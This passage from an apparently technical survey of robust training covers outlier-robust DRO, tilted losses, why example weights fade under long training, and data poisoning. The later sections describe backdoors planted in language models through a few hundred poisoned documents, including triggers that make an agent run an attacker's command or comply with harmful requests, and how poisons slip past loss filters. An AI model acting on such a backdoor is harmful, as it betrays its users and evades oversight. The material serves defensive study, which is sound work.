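DORO improved on the matching DRO method in every case, but several of the gains were small. On CelebA, adding the filter to CVaR gained nearly 6 points, and the 95% confidence intervals barely avoid overlapping. With χ²-DRO the gain was half a point, well within the uncertainty. Protecting the worst group also lowered average accuracy, which on CelebA was 95.0% with ERM but 82.8% with CVaR.

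DORO also made training steadier. On CelebA, the standard deviation of average test accuracy across epochs was 11.5 points with CVaR, 4.0 with CVaR-DORO and 0.7 with ERM. Worst-group accuracy still varied by 16.8 points with CVaR-DORO, so the result depends heavily on which epoch is chosen. Zhai and colleagues chose the epoch using a validation set with group labels, which someone who needs DORO may not have.

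The filter can also remove the examples that DRO is supposed to protect. The smallest group in CelebA makes up about 0.8% of the data. If its members had the largest losses, a filter with ε = 1% could discard all of them. The worst-group results suggest that this did not happen on a large scale, but the algorithm doesn't prevent it.

### What the theory of DORO leaves open

Zhai and colleagues prove a guarantee for the model that minimises the DORO objective exactly, under Huber's mixture model. Let σ be the root-mean-square loss of that model on clean data. In the version that Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas restate, the model's CVaR on clean data is within

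4σ√ε / α

of the best possible. No method can improve on the order √ε under the same assumption. The division by α matters, though, because protecting small groups requires a small α. With ε = 0.01 and α = 0.1, the bound is 4σ, which is too loose to be of much use.

Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas also object that the guarantee doesn't cover the algorithm people would run. The batch procedure has no proof of convergence, and they give an example where it fails. The task is to estimate a mean with α = 1, so DORO reduces to trimming. The clean data follow a standard normal distribution in d dimensions, and a fraction ε of the data sits at the single point (√d, 0, …, 0).

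Take d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, so the outliers are at (100, 0, …, 0). Nearly all the clean points are also about 100 from the true mean, because many small deviations add up in high dimensions. Training starts at the mean of all the data, (10, 0, …, 0). The squared distance from there is 8,100 for the outliers and about 10,100 for a typical clean point. The filter therefore drops only clean points, which raises the outliers' share from 10% to 11% and the error from 10 to about 11. Diakonikolas and Kane warned about this problem in high dimensions.

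They also criticise the assumption behind the guarantee, which limits the moments of the losses rather than those of the data. For mean estimation, the guarantee implies an error of order ε^(1/4), whereas other methods achieve ε^(3/4) under a comparable assumption. At 1% contamination, these errors are about 0.32 and 0.03, ignoring constants.

### A guarantee for contamination and shift together

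In their own formulation, Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas keep the two problems apart. An adversary first replaces a fraction ε of a sample from the clean distribution P₀. The test distribution Q may then differ from P₀, not from the contaminated data, by a limited amount. The goal is to minimise

max over Q with W₁(P₀, Q) ≤ ρ of [expected loss under Q].

W₁ is the Wasserstein-1 distance, the smallest average distance examples must move to turn one distribution into the other. In the main version, only the inputs can move, not the labels. When ρ = 0, the problem is ordinary outlier-robust learning, and when ε = 0, it is ordinary DRO.

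The guarantee applies to models whose loss depends on the input x only through a weighted sum w·x, where w is the parameter vector. It also requires three conditions:

- The loss is convex in w·x, and its slope never exceeds a constant ζ. Logistic loss, absolute error and Huber's loss qualify. Squared error does not, because a tiny shift could make its expected value infinite.
- The clean inputs have a variance of at most σ² in every direction.
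- A technical condition on the loss lets the algorithm compute each step efficiently.

Under these conditions, the worst case has a simple form. Moving an input by a distance r changes w·x by at most r‖w‖ and the loss by at most ζr‖w‖. If the average movement is at most ρ, the expected loss can rise by at most ρζ‖w‖, and an earlier result shows that the worst shift attains this limit. The objective is therefore

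expected loss on clean data + ρζ‖w‖.

This removes the inner maximum, but the clean data are still unknown. Each update of w depends on a weighted sum of the inputs, which outliers can distort, so the algorithm replaces the sum with a robust estimate. It computes this estimate by repeatedly finding the direction in which the points vary most and lowering the weights of the points furthest from the mean in that direction. In the example with 10,000 dimensions, the variance is about 900 along the first axis and about 1 along every other, so this procedure easily finds the outliers that DORO misses.

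With a sample size of order d log d / ε, the result is, with high probability, within

O(σζ‖w*‖√ε)

of the best achievable objective, where w* is the best parameter vector. The error does not otherwise grow with the number of dimensions. It has the same order in ε as the unavoidable error for a mean when only the variance has a limit. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas describe this as the first such guarantee with an efficient algorithm. The algorithm needs a value for ε and an upper limit on ‖w*‖, and the proof does not extend to neural networks.

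This kind of shift also differs from the one that CVaR and group DRO address. The objective is a plain average of the losses plus a penalty on large parameters, so it gives no extra weight to rare cases. It protects against small changes in the inputs, such as a recalibrated sensor, but offers little protection for a small group. It probably combines so easily with outlier removal because only outlier removal changes how much each example counts.

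*Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a result for group DRO that allows arbitrary errors in the labels. The model is a single neuron, which applies a simple non-linear function to w·x. The result assumes known groups and inputs that are well spread and rarely extreme. The squared distance between the estimate and the best parameter vector is at most a constant times the best model's loss on its worst group, plus a small error. However, "best" means best on the recorded data, including the wrong labels. If one group contains very large errors, the best model moves towards them and its loss is large, so the guarantee is of little use. In the example with two sensors, the corresponding target would be 4.1.

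### Tilting within groups and between them

If the training data has group labels, one can weaken outliers within each group and strengthen the groups that do badly. Li and colleagues do this with two tilts. They first compute a tilted loss R_g for each group g with a tilt τ, and then combine the groups with a second tilt t:

J(t, τ; θ) = (1/t) · ln[Σ (n_g/n) · e^(tR_g)],

where the sum runs over the groups and n_g is the number of examples in group g. With a negative τ and a positive t, an example loses weight if its loss is large for its group, and a group gains weight if its tilted loss is large compared with other groups. If τ = t, the formula reduces to an ordinary tilt over all examples.

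In the two-sensor example, with τ = −2, a very large t and a start at 2.5, the reading at 10 has practically no weight within the second sensor's group. The estimate settles at 1.15, the mean of that sensor's two good readings, whereas group DRO gave 4.1. It does not reach 1.0 because the bad reading still adds about 0.2 to the second sensor's tilted loss, enough to make this sensor the worst group and give it all the weight between groups. A smaller t would bring the estimate closer to 1.0.

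Li and colleagues tested the combination on HIV-1 data, where the task is to predict whether one of the virus's enzymes will cut a given protein fragment. The training data had 30% random noise and 20 examples of the common class for every example of the rare one. Accuracy on the rare class was:

| Method | Rare-class accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain average (ERM) | 24.0% |
| A DRO method | 5.1% |
| Two-level tilting | 77.8% |

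DRO, which is meant to help with rare cases, did much worse on them here than the plain average. Two-level tilting did far better than both, although Li and colleagues report that a much more complicated method did better still. With this much noise and imbalance, a rule that only strengthens or only weakens large losses is likely to do poorly on one of the two classes.

Two-level tilting compares favourably with DORO when group labels exist. DORO ranks all the examples in a batch together, so a rare but correct example is ranked against examples from much easier groups, whereas tilting within groups compares it only with examples from its own group. However, two-level tilting adds a second parameter to set and relies on the groups being right. When the groups are classes, a wrong label also puts an example in the wrong group, and a class with many such examples can gain weight because of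 these errors.

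## When long training cancels the weights

Tilting and many learned weightings leave every example with at least a small positive weight. In a small model, an example with a small weight has little influence on the result. But a model with enough parameters to fit every training example can, if trained long enough, reach the same solution it would have reached without weights.

### The same destination at a different speed

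Suppose a quantity equals 1.0 everywhere, and there are two readings of it: a correct 1.0 at position 0 and a 10, with a misplaced decimal point, at position 1. The model is a straight line a + bx, which can fit both readings exactly. The correct reading has a weight of 1 and the bad one a weight of w. Gradient descent starts at a = b = 0 and minimises the weighted sum of ½(error)² with a step size of 0.1. The model then predicts the following at position 0.5, where the right answer is 1.0:

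| Steps | w = 1 | w = 0.01 | w = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 5.5 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 1.0 |

Only one line passes through both readings. Its loss is zero under any weights, so training reaches it for every positive w, and a weight of 0.01 only makes training about 40 times slower. The six readings in earlier sections did not have this problem because no single number fits them all. With a weight of 0.01 on the reading at 10, their weighted mean is 1.02, and further training does not change it.

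### Why classifiers ignore the weights in the end

For two classes, cross-entropy is ln(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is the score multiplied by the label (+1 or −1). The data are separable if some parameter vector θ gives every example a positive margin. In a linear model, doubling that θ doubles every margin and lowers every loss, so no finite θ is best. Training keeps making θ longer, so only its direction can converge.

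Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that without weights on the examples, gradient descent settles on the max-margin direction, which keeps the decision boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, prove that it settles on the same direction with any fixed weights between 1/M and M, for some constant M.

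The reason is that the loss is close to e^(−m) once the margin is large, and

w · e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w)).

A weight of 0.01 has the same effect as adding 4.6 to the example's margin. As the margins grow without limit, this fixed amount matters less and less. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) gives a simpler argument for whole-number weights. A weight of 3 is the same as three copies of the example, and extra copies do not change which boundary is furthest from the nearest points.

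Training can take extremely long to cancel the weights. In Xu and colleagues' bound, the distance from the max-margin direction shrinks in proportion to 1/ln(t) after t steps, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps. Suppose a positive example is at x = 1, a negative one with a weight of 0.01 is at x = −1, and the score is θx + b. Without weights, the boundary is at 0. With the loss e^(−m) and a step size of 0.1, the weighted boundary is at −0.66 after 1,000 steps, −0.30 after 100,000 and −0.19 after 10 million.

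However, from the first step, the down-weighted example is on the side of the boundary that matches its label. If that label is wrong, the model predicts that wrong label long before the boundary settles.

### The theorem on generalised reweighting

The weights in most of the rules discussed so far change during training. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022), by the team that proposed DORO, therefore defines a broader class called generalised reweighting algorithms. At step t, such an algorithm gives example i a weight qᵢ(t), with the weights adding up to 1, and takes a gradient step on the weighted average loss. The class includes fixed weights, group DRO and, in principle, any rule that recomputes weights from current losses.

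Their simplest result concerns linear models with squared error and more parameters than examples. Many parameter vectors then have zero loss, but if the inputs xᵢ are linearly independent, every weighting that brings the training loss to zero reaches the same one from a given starting point. This is because each step changes θ by a weighted sum of the inputs, so the total change is always a combination of them. Exactly one such combination fits every label.

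The next result gives conditions under which the loss does reach zero:

- Each weight qᵢ(t) converges to a fixed value.
- All of those values are positive.
- The step size is small enough.

Under similar conditions, the result extends to very wide fully connected networks trained with squared error. After long training, the difference between the outputs with and without weights, on any test input within a bounded region, shrinks at least as fast as width^(−1/4), so halving the bound requires a network 16 times as wide. For the logistic loss, Zhai and colleagues prove convergence to the max-margin direction only in linear models, because a network's parameters would grow without limit and the linear approximation used in the wide-network proof would no longer hold.

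The proofs apply to networks much wider than the ones people train, and they assume no early stopping. The positivity condition, though, is easy to meet unintentionally. Tilted weights, for example, meet it because they all approach 1/n as the losses go to zero.

### How the effect fades in practice

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, observed the problem before there was a proof for weighted losses. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network called dogs. After 1,000 epochs there was no clear relationship left. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on a test image, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point.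 (The first figure uses majority votes over nine runs, which are steadier than single runs, so the two are not quite comparable.)

The result was similar when they flipped 5% of the labels in each class. But they weighted whole classes, so the experiment did not test whether giving only the mislabeled examples a low weight would have kept the network from learning the wrong labels.

The effect of the weights faded slowly. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases. With the more extreme weights, the share of pairs it classified as paraphrases took over 100 epochs to stabilise, whereas people usually fine-tune BERT for three or four.

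Weight decay (L2 regularisation), which penalises large parameters, partly restored the weights' effect, as did early stopping, but dropout did not. Byrd and Lipton explain that weight decay prevents the very large parameters that make the nearest examples dominate the loss, whereas dropout does not penalise them. Some effect also survived in a residual network with batch normalisation, but Byrd and Lipton could not determine why.

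*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) explains the early benefit of weighting. In its simplified model, the time needed to learn a distinction between classes is inversely proportional to the distinction's strength in the label data. If common classes have R times as many examples as rare ones, the distinctions among common classes are about √R times stronger, so the model learns them about √R times faster. Suitable weights make all the distinctions equally fast to learn, but the final state is the same as without weights. In a small test on handwritten digits with R = 10, an ordinary network took until step 183 to tell the two rare classes apart, whereas a weighted one had learned all the distinctions by step 70.

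### Zero weights and very small ones

A weight of exactly zero removes an example from training, however long training runs. Byrd and Lipton found that leaving out part of a class changed the final network's predictions, and that weighting the losses to compensate did not undo the change. Trimming and loss clipping can give outliers a weight of zero, so they can still limit the outliers' influence after long training.

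This probably helps explain the results of Zhang and Sabuncu's 100-epoch experiment, described in the section on clipping. Generalised cross-entropy ended up barely ahead of plain cross-entropy, while its truncated version, which gives some examples zero weight, stayed far ahead.

In a limited training run, an example's influence depends roughly on its weight multiplied by the number of epochs. A weight of 0.01 over 200 epochs adds up to two ordinary passes over the example, which may be too few for the model to memorise it. A weight of 0.1 adds up to 20 passes. The outlier in the tilting example had a weight below 10⁻²⁴, which is effectively zero.

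The same arithmetic applies to trimming when the selection changes every epoch. If a bad example is kept 5% of the time, the model trains on it about ten times in 200 epochs. Dropping examples permanently, as in *Step-E*, prevents this, but any good examples dropped by mistake are also lost.

### Conflicting data and heavier tails

The weights permanently affect the solution when the model cannot fit all the training data. Xu and colleagues prove this for linear models on data that such models cannot separate. It can also happen with a large model if identical inputs have different labels. Suppose the same photograph appears once as "cat" with a weight of 1 and once as "dog" with a weight of 0.1. The weighted cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.1/1.1, or about 9%, and longer training cannot lower it further.

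The shape of the loss also matters. Wang and colleagues attribute the cancellation to the exponential tail of cross-entropy and propose a loss that falls as 1/m^α at large margins, for some α > 0. With α = 1, a weight of 0.01 turns 1/m into 1/(100m), so it multiplies the margin by 100 instead of adding to it, and that factor stays the same however large the margins get. In the example with points at 1 and −1, the boundary settles permanently at −0.65.

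Wang and colleagues kept training networks after they reached 100% training accuracy on two image tasks with unbalanced data. Weights had little effect with cross-entropy, but networks trained with the new loss and weights were up to 9 points more accurate. The new loss is less useful against wrong labels, because in their analysis every training example still ends up with a positive margin, including those with low weights. The model therefore still learns a wrong label, although the loss changes the size of its margin.

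### One pass or many

When training makes a single pass over the data, each example produces one update in proportion to its weight, and no later passes add to the influence of a down-weighted example. Duplicates are an exception, since 100 copies with a weight of 0.01 each count as much as one ordinary example. A language model's loss also stays well above zero on new text, because nobody can predict every next word.

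In *Beyond Data Schedule*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the best recent evidence that the effect of weighting lasts under these conditions. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens, seven-eighths general web text and one-eighth mathematics. Doubling the relative weight of the mathematics losses, with the same data in the same order, raised accuracy on school mathematics problems from 27.7% to 38.6% and slightly improved general knowledge.

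In longer runs that included code, the weights were set automatically from each domain's average loss. The average gain over five benchmarks grew from 5.9 points at 120 billion tokens to 7.8 points at 240 billion. The data pools were larger than the amounts used, so no text had to be repeated. Each figure comes from a single run, and the weights applied to whole domains, none of them deliberately contaminated. The study therefore shows that weights can keep their effect in one pass, but it doesn't show that a model would fail to learn down-weighted errors.

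But single-pass training is becoming less typical. As good human-written text runs short, *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) describes a shift from whether to reuse data to how. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), the best checkpoint came at epoch 32 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and at epoch 240 for one with 153 million. These epoch counts are in the range where Byrd and Lipton saw the effect of loss weights fade, although the models may still be far from fitting all their text.

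Fine-tuning can get much closer. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports near-perfect memorisation of the training answers after 16 epochs, with either 200 or 3,200 examples. Accuracy on new problems kept improving, so someone using this recipe would have good reason to keep training into the range where weights may cancel.

Direct evidence of cancellation in fine-tuned language models is weak. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) changed the weights of examples that seemed especially influential and found unstable effects that did not grow consistently with the size of the change. But deleting the examples also had unstable effects, and deletion should have worked if cancellation were the cause. The estimates of which examples were influential may have been wrong instead.

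### Recognising and preventing it

The clearest symptom is that the unweighted training loss on the down-weighted examples goes to zero late in training. This barely changes the weighted average. If a tenth of the examples have a weight of 0.01 and a loss of 3.1 each, they add only about 0.003 to the average, so their unweighted loss needs to be plotted separately. A falling loss is harmless if the labels are correct and the model has learned to predict them from other examples, but if the labels are random errors, the model can only have memorised them.

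Rules that strengthen examples have the same weakness. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, compared group DRO with ERM on CelebA, where the smallest group was blond men. Test accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Training | Average, ERM | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.8 | 94.7 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
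| Strong weight decay | 95.8 | 93.5 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | 94.6 | 91.8 | 25.0 | 88.3 |

With standard training, ERM and group DRO both fitted nearly every training example, and group DRO made no difference. Weight decay and early stopping did not help the worst group under ERM, so the large gains came from combining them with group DRO. The cancellation was incomplete on a set of bird photographs, where group DRO reached 76.9% accuracy on the worst group against 60.0% for ERM, even though both had 100% training accuracy.

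Early stopping requires the least computation of the remedies, and it directly limits memorisation. However, it lowered group DRO's average accuracy on CelebA by about three points, and it prevents the model from learning whatever it would have learned later from rare or difficult examples. Choosing when to stop also requires trusted validation data.

Weight decay has to be strong enough to worsen the fit to the training data. For very wide networks trained with squared error, Zhai and colleagues prove that if the training loss still ends below ε, the outputs differ from those of ordinary training by at most order √ε. Sagawa and colleagues used a penalty 1,000 times the usual one on CelebA. On a language task, they found that stronger weight decay did not help. Byrd and Lipton object that the effect of a given weight then depends on the strength of the penalty, which there is no principled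 way to choose.

Another option is to keep the features of a trained network fixed and retrain only its last layer, with fewer parameters than examples. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, show that weights still work in this case but need to be larger than usual. For two classes, let π be the rare class's share of the data, r = (1−π)/π the usual weight for it, and δ the number of parameters per example. With squared error and normally distributed features, the weight that equalises the two error rates is

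r + (r − 1) · δ/(2π − δ), as long as δ < 2π.

For π = 0.2 and δ = 0.2, this gives a weight of 7 instead of the usual 4. If δ is 2π or more, no weight equalises the error rates. Discarding examples from the common class until the classes are equal in size also works, but in this example it would remove 60% of the data and raise δ to 0.5, which increases the error on both classes. Fixed features do not help if the original network has already memorised the wrong labels.

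For examples that are very probably wrong, a weight of zero is simpler than any of these remedies and loses little useful information. For doubtful examples, a small positive weight with early stopping is probably better, because many of them may be correct.

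## Poisons designed to look ordinary

Permanently dropping bad examples requires a way to tell them from correct ones. Random errors usually have larger losses at some stage of training, but an attacker can choose poisons (training examples designed to change what the model learns) whose losses look ordinary.

### Lower accuracy or a hidden trigger

Some poisons lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. A test on clean data reveals the damage, which shrinks as the contamination rate ε falls. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) compared the perplexity (e raised to the average loss per token) of language models trained with and without poisoned text, measured on clean text. The relative increase in perplexity was roughly proportional to a power of ε. They prove that if the objective depends smoothly enough on ε near the best clean model, the power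 is generally 2, so halving ε cuts the increase to a quarter. The powers they measured were not whole numbers and varied with model size and training time, which suggests that the smoothness assumption fails in practice.

A backdoor changes the output only when the input contains a trigger, such as the watermark in Shen and Sanghavi's images. Accuracy on clean test data can stay the same, so an ordinary evaluation won't reveal the backdoor.

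### How a bad example gets a small loss

Loss-based rules usually measure losses under a model that has already trained on the poisons. If the poisons have changed the model enough, it fits them better than it fits the good data.

Suppose 90 good points lie on the line y = x, at x = 1 or x = −1, and 10 bad points lie at x = 10, y = 0. The model is y = θx with loss ½(θx − y)², so the right answer is θ = 1. Minimizing the plain average of the losses gives θ = 90/(90 + 1,000) = 0.083.

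| Points | Loss at θ = 0.083 | Gradient at θ = 0.083 | Loss at θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 good | 0.42 | −0.92 | 0 |
| 10 bad | 0.34 | 8.26 | 50 |

At the plain fit, every bad point has a smaller loss than every good one. Trimming the 10% of points with the largest losses therefore removes ten good points and moves θ to 0.074, even further from 1. The exact trimmed-loss estimate is still 1, because all 90 good points have zero loss there, but the iterative procedure never reaches it when started from the plain fit.

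Even an exact minimiser can fail if the bad examples agree closely enough with one another. With a strong negative tilt, for example, the model can fit a tight cluster of outliers and give less weight to a larger but more scattered group of good examples.

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested data filters against a deliberate attacker. They took data with 3% poison, filtered it in one of five ways, including by loss, and trained linear classifiers on what remained. Each filter removed 5% of every class, so it could in principle have removed all the poisons. Even with the most effective filter, test error rose from 3% to 24% on classifying emails as spam or not, and from 12% to 29% on film reviews. They conclude that poisons "need not have high loss" under the poisoned model, and that each can look normal if the attacker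 coordinates them.

The loss filter did give some protection. It limited an older attack, which didn't take losses into account, to 10% error on the emails, and none of the existing attacks tested got past the filters. The new attacks also had large advantages, since the attacker knew the clean data, the test set and the training procedure. When the defender switched to a different optimiser or loss function, the loss filter caused problems for all three new attacks. On a set of handwritten ones and sevens, the attack tested had almost no effect.

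They also warn that stronger weight decay, one of the remedies in the previous section, can make a classifier more vulnerable because it becomes less able to fit the few poisons, which presumably then distort the rest of the model. Filters based on a network's internal features have a similar weakness to the loss filter. According to *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022), these filters assume that poisons lie far from the clean data, but a stronger attack can produce poisons that don't.

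### Backdoors that networks learn late or early

Trimming nearly eliminated the backdoor in Shen and Sanghavi's own tests of the method. They trimmed 2% of the examples in each round, while watermarked images made up about 0.5% of the training set. They ran four rounds with early stopping and then one full round. Across four pairs of classes, the share of watermarked test images that received the attacker's label fell from nearly all to between 0.1% and 1.3%. Accuracy on clean images changed by at most about half a percentage point. The method relied on the network learning the poisons later than the clean images, and it performed poorly without the early-stopped rounds.

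By contrast, *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) reports that for all nine attacks tested, the average loss on backdoor examples fell much faster than on clean ones in the first few epochs. It fell fastest for the strongest attacks. Trimming the highest losses would then discard mostly clean images. If 5% of the images were poisoned and trimming removed 5%, all of them clean, the poisons' share would rise to about 5.3%. Self-paced learning would probably do even worse, because it would select the poisons first.

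The poisoning rate probably explains much of the disagreement. In *BackdoorBench* (2024), a comparison of many attacks and defences, networks usually learned poisons faster than clean examples, and the gap grew with the share of poisons. But in some cases with BadNets, an early attack that uses a small visible mark, the loss on poisons was no lower than on clean images. Shen and Sanghavi's poisons were rare and carried small marks, so their result fits this pattern.

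Some defences therefore flag examples whose loss is unusually low early in training. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* isolates these examples and then trains the model to unlearn the backdoor. But some clean examples are just as easy to learn, and *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) notes that no fixed loss threshold precisely separates them from the poisoned ones. Someone who doesn't know the attack can't tell whether to distrust the examples with the largest losses or those with the smallest.

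### A few hundred documents

Researchers had usually described the size of a poisoning attack as a percentage of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the percentage is what matters. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, pretrained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest saw more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They also trained versions of the two smallest models on half and twice as much text.

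Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. The documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The experiment used 72 models, with three random seeds for each combination of settings.

The backdoor failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and worked at every size with 250 or 500. In the successful cases, adding the trigger raised the perplexity of the output by more than 200, and an increase of 50 already means visibly worse text. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's.

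The training curves make it unlikely that larger models needed more poisoned documents. In Anthropic's account of the study, the attack began to work after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents in the smallest model and after 100 to 125 in the two largest. Without these curves, an increase from 110 to 240 documents would have gone unnoticed, because the study tested only three document counts.

Souly and colleagues found the same dependence on the count in two other settings. They gave a 6.9-billion-parameter model a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. The backdoor's success depended mainly on how many poisons the model had trained on, whether these made up 0.1% or 5% of the data. They also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

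The study does not establish whether the pattern holds above 13 billion parameters or for more complex behaviour. It also did not test whether the backdoors would survive realistic post-training, the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more harmful behaviour. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text so that an agent would run an attacker's command, and the backdoor survived post-training on clean data. With the more effective of two triggers, at least one of 32 attempts succeeded on 13% of prompts for a 0.6-billion-parameter model and on 93% for a 4-billion-parameter model. The poisoned models' average score on standard benchmarks stayed within a point of the clean models'. In a single run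 with the other trigger, 2,500 poisoned documents produced the behaviour on only 1.4% of prompts, so some behaviours seem to need far more than 250 documents.

### Does the count always matter more than the share?

*SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters. The number of poisoned examples again determined whether the model learned a backdoor. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced one, even when poisons made up nearly half the data, and backdoors became common from about 1,000. Near that boundary, the result depended on the random seed, and the training loss showed no sign of a backdoor.

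*Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports the reverse for a poison that makes a model bring up a chosen subject. A set with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 had as much effect as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. One possible reason is that clean examples can weaken the effect of a poison that acts on ordinary prompts, but not that of a backdoor, because they never contain its trigger.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) suggests another part of the explanation. It analyses a theoretical model of a single neuron and finds that small amounts of poison are much more effective when the neuron learns to detect the trigger. If the poisoned fraction falls by a factor of 10,000, the trigger has to be only 10 times stronger, compared with 100 times when the neuron cannot learn to detect it.

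Clean data can strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found poisons that had little effect alone but created a backdoor when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The clean examples make clear which feature of the poisons goes with the bad behaviour. In one test, a model trained only on poisons gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, no more than before training. When poisons made up 20% of the mixture, the rate rose to 16% when the trigger was present. A rule that scores each example separately can't detect an effect that depends on the combination.

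### Why a contamination rate is the wrong setting for backdoors

Both trimming and the adaptive threshold of Talak and colleagues require an estimate of the contamination rate. If an attack needs a fixed number of poisons, its contamination rate approaches zero as the data set grows, but the danger stays the same.

In practice, ordinary errors would determine how much data to trim. Suppose that 1% of a corpus of 100 million documents is faulty in the usual ways, and someone trims the 1% with the largest losses. This discards a million documents, but it removes 250 poisons only if their losses are among the million largest. The gibberish in Souly and colleagues' main test probably would have been removed, at least before the model learned the backdoor, because random tokens have very large losses, but they did not test such a filter. A fluent poison need not have an unusual loss, and *Pretraining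 Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports that the quality filters used for web text did not single out planted text.

Error bounds that depend on ε are equally uninformative here. At a rate of 0.00016%, a bound of order σ√ε is about 0.0013σ, ignoring constants. This suggests that the average loss on clean data is almost perfect, but the backdoor could still work every time, because clean data almost never contains the trigger.

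### Looking for a shared direction

For poisons that lower overall accuracy, there is an alternative with guarantees. To shift the solution, bad examples need gradients that are large and point in a similar direction. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, search for that direction, using methods for estimating a mean from contaminated data. Their algorithm, SEVER, works as follows:

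1. Train the model as usual on the current data.
2. Compute each example's gradient gᵢ at the trained parameters, and the average gradient ḡ.
3. Find the direction v, a vector of length 1, along which the gradients vary most.
4. Give each example the score [(gᵢ − ḡ)·v]².
5. If the variance along v is no larger than clean data could produce, stop. Otherwise remove some of the examples with the highest scores and return to step 1.

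In the 100-point example, the average gradient at θ = 0.083 is zero, so the good points score 0.92² = 0.84 and the bad ones 8.26² = 68, even though the bad points have smaller losses. Removing the bad points gives θ = 1. Because this example has only one parameter, gradient size alone would have been enough to identify them. In thousands of dimensions, clean gradients can be just as large as bad ones, and only the direction the bad gradients share distinguishes them.

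A short calculation shows why variance is the right thing to check. If a fraction ε of the gradients moves the average by δ along some direction, those gradients must lie about δ/ε from the clean average. They then add roughly

ε · (δ/ε)² = δ²/ε

to the variance in that direction. At ε = 0.01, a shift of half a standard deviation adds 25 times the clean variance. Conversely, if the variance is at most a constant times σ² in every direction, the shift can be at most of order σ√ε.

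SEVER's guarantee assumes that the clean gradients have variance at most σ² in every direction, whatever the parameters, and that their average over the sample is close to the true average. With probability at least 9/10, SEVER then returns parameters at which the gradient of the true expected loss has length at most of order σ√ε, plus the optimiser's own error. This bound doesn't grow with the number of parameters and holds under the strong contamination model. If the expected loss is convex, its value at those parameters is also within order rσ√ε of the lowest possible, where r is the radius of the region of allowed parameters, again apart from the optimiser's error.

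Diakonikolas and colleagues tested a simpler version of SEVER on linear models. It removes a fixed fraction of the examples in each of a fixed number of rounds. On spam data with 1% poison from Koh and colleagues' attack, its worst error was 7.3%, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for the other methods and 3% without poison. On drug data with 10% outliers, its squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the others and 1.23 on clean data. Most of the other filters did worse on the drug data than removing nothing, because they mainly discarded good examples.

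SEVER can also miss poisons at first. At 3% poison, six of 48 attacks on the spam data caused much larger errors, up to 13.5%. The classifier fitted some of the poisons correctly, so their gradients were zero. SEVER could detect them only after removing other poisons, and a third round of filtering brought the error down to 7.4% or less.

### Why SEVER is hard to scale

A large network has the same problem on a much larger scale. If it memorises every example, all the gradients approach zero and none stands out. The gradients would have to come from earlier in training, where the guarantee does not apply.

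Computation is another obstacle. For 50,000 images and a network with 10 million parameters, the gradients make up a table of 500 billion numbers. A program can find v without storing the table, but only by recomputing every example's gradient several times. It also has to retrain the model after each removal. The statistical step is fast. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas point to robust mean estimators that run in nearly linear time with few passes over the data.

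The guarantee also requires about d/ε examples for d parameters, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With 10 million parameters and ε = 0.01, that is about a billion examples. The variance of clean gradients can also be large in some directions. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that real data often has a few directions with much larger variance than the rest. A rare group of correct examples could produce such a direction, since its gradients may be similar to one another but different from the rest, and SEVER might then remove the group.

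### What any method can promise at rate ε

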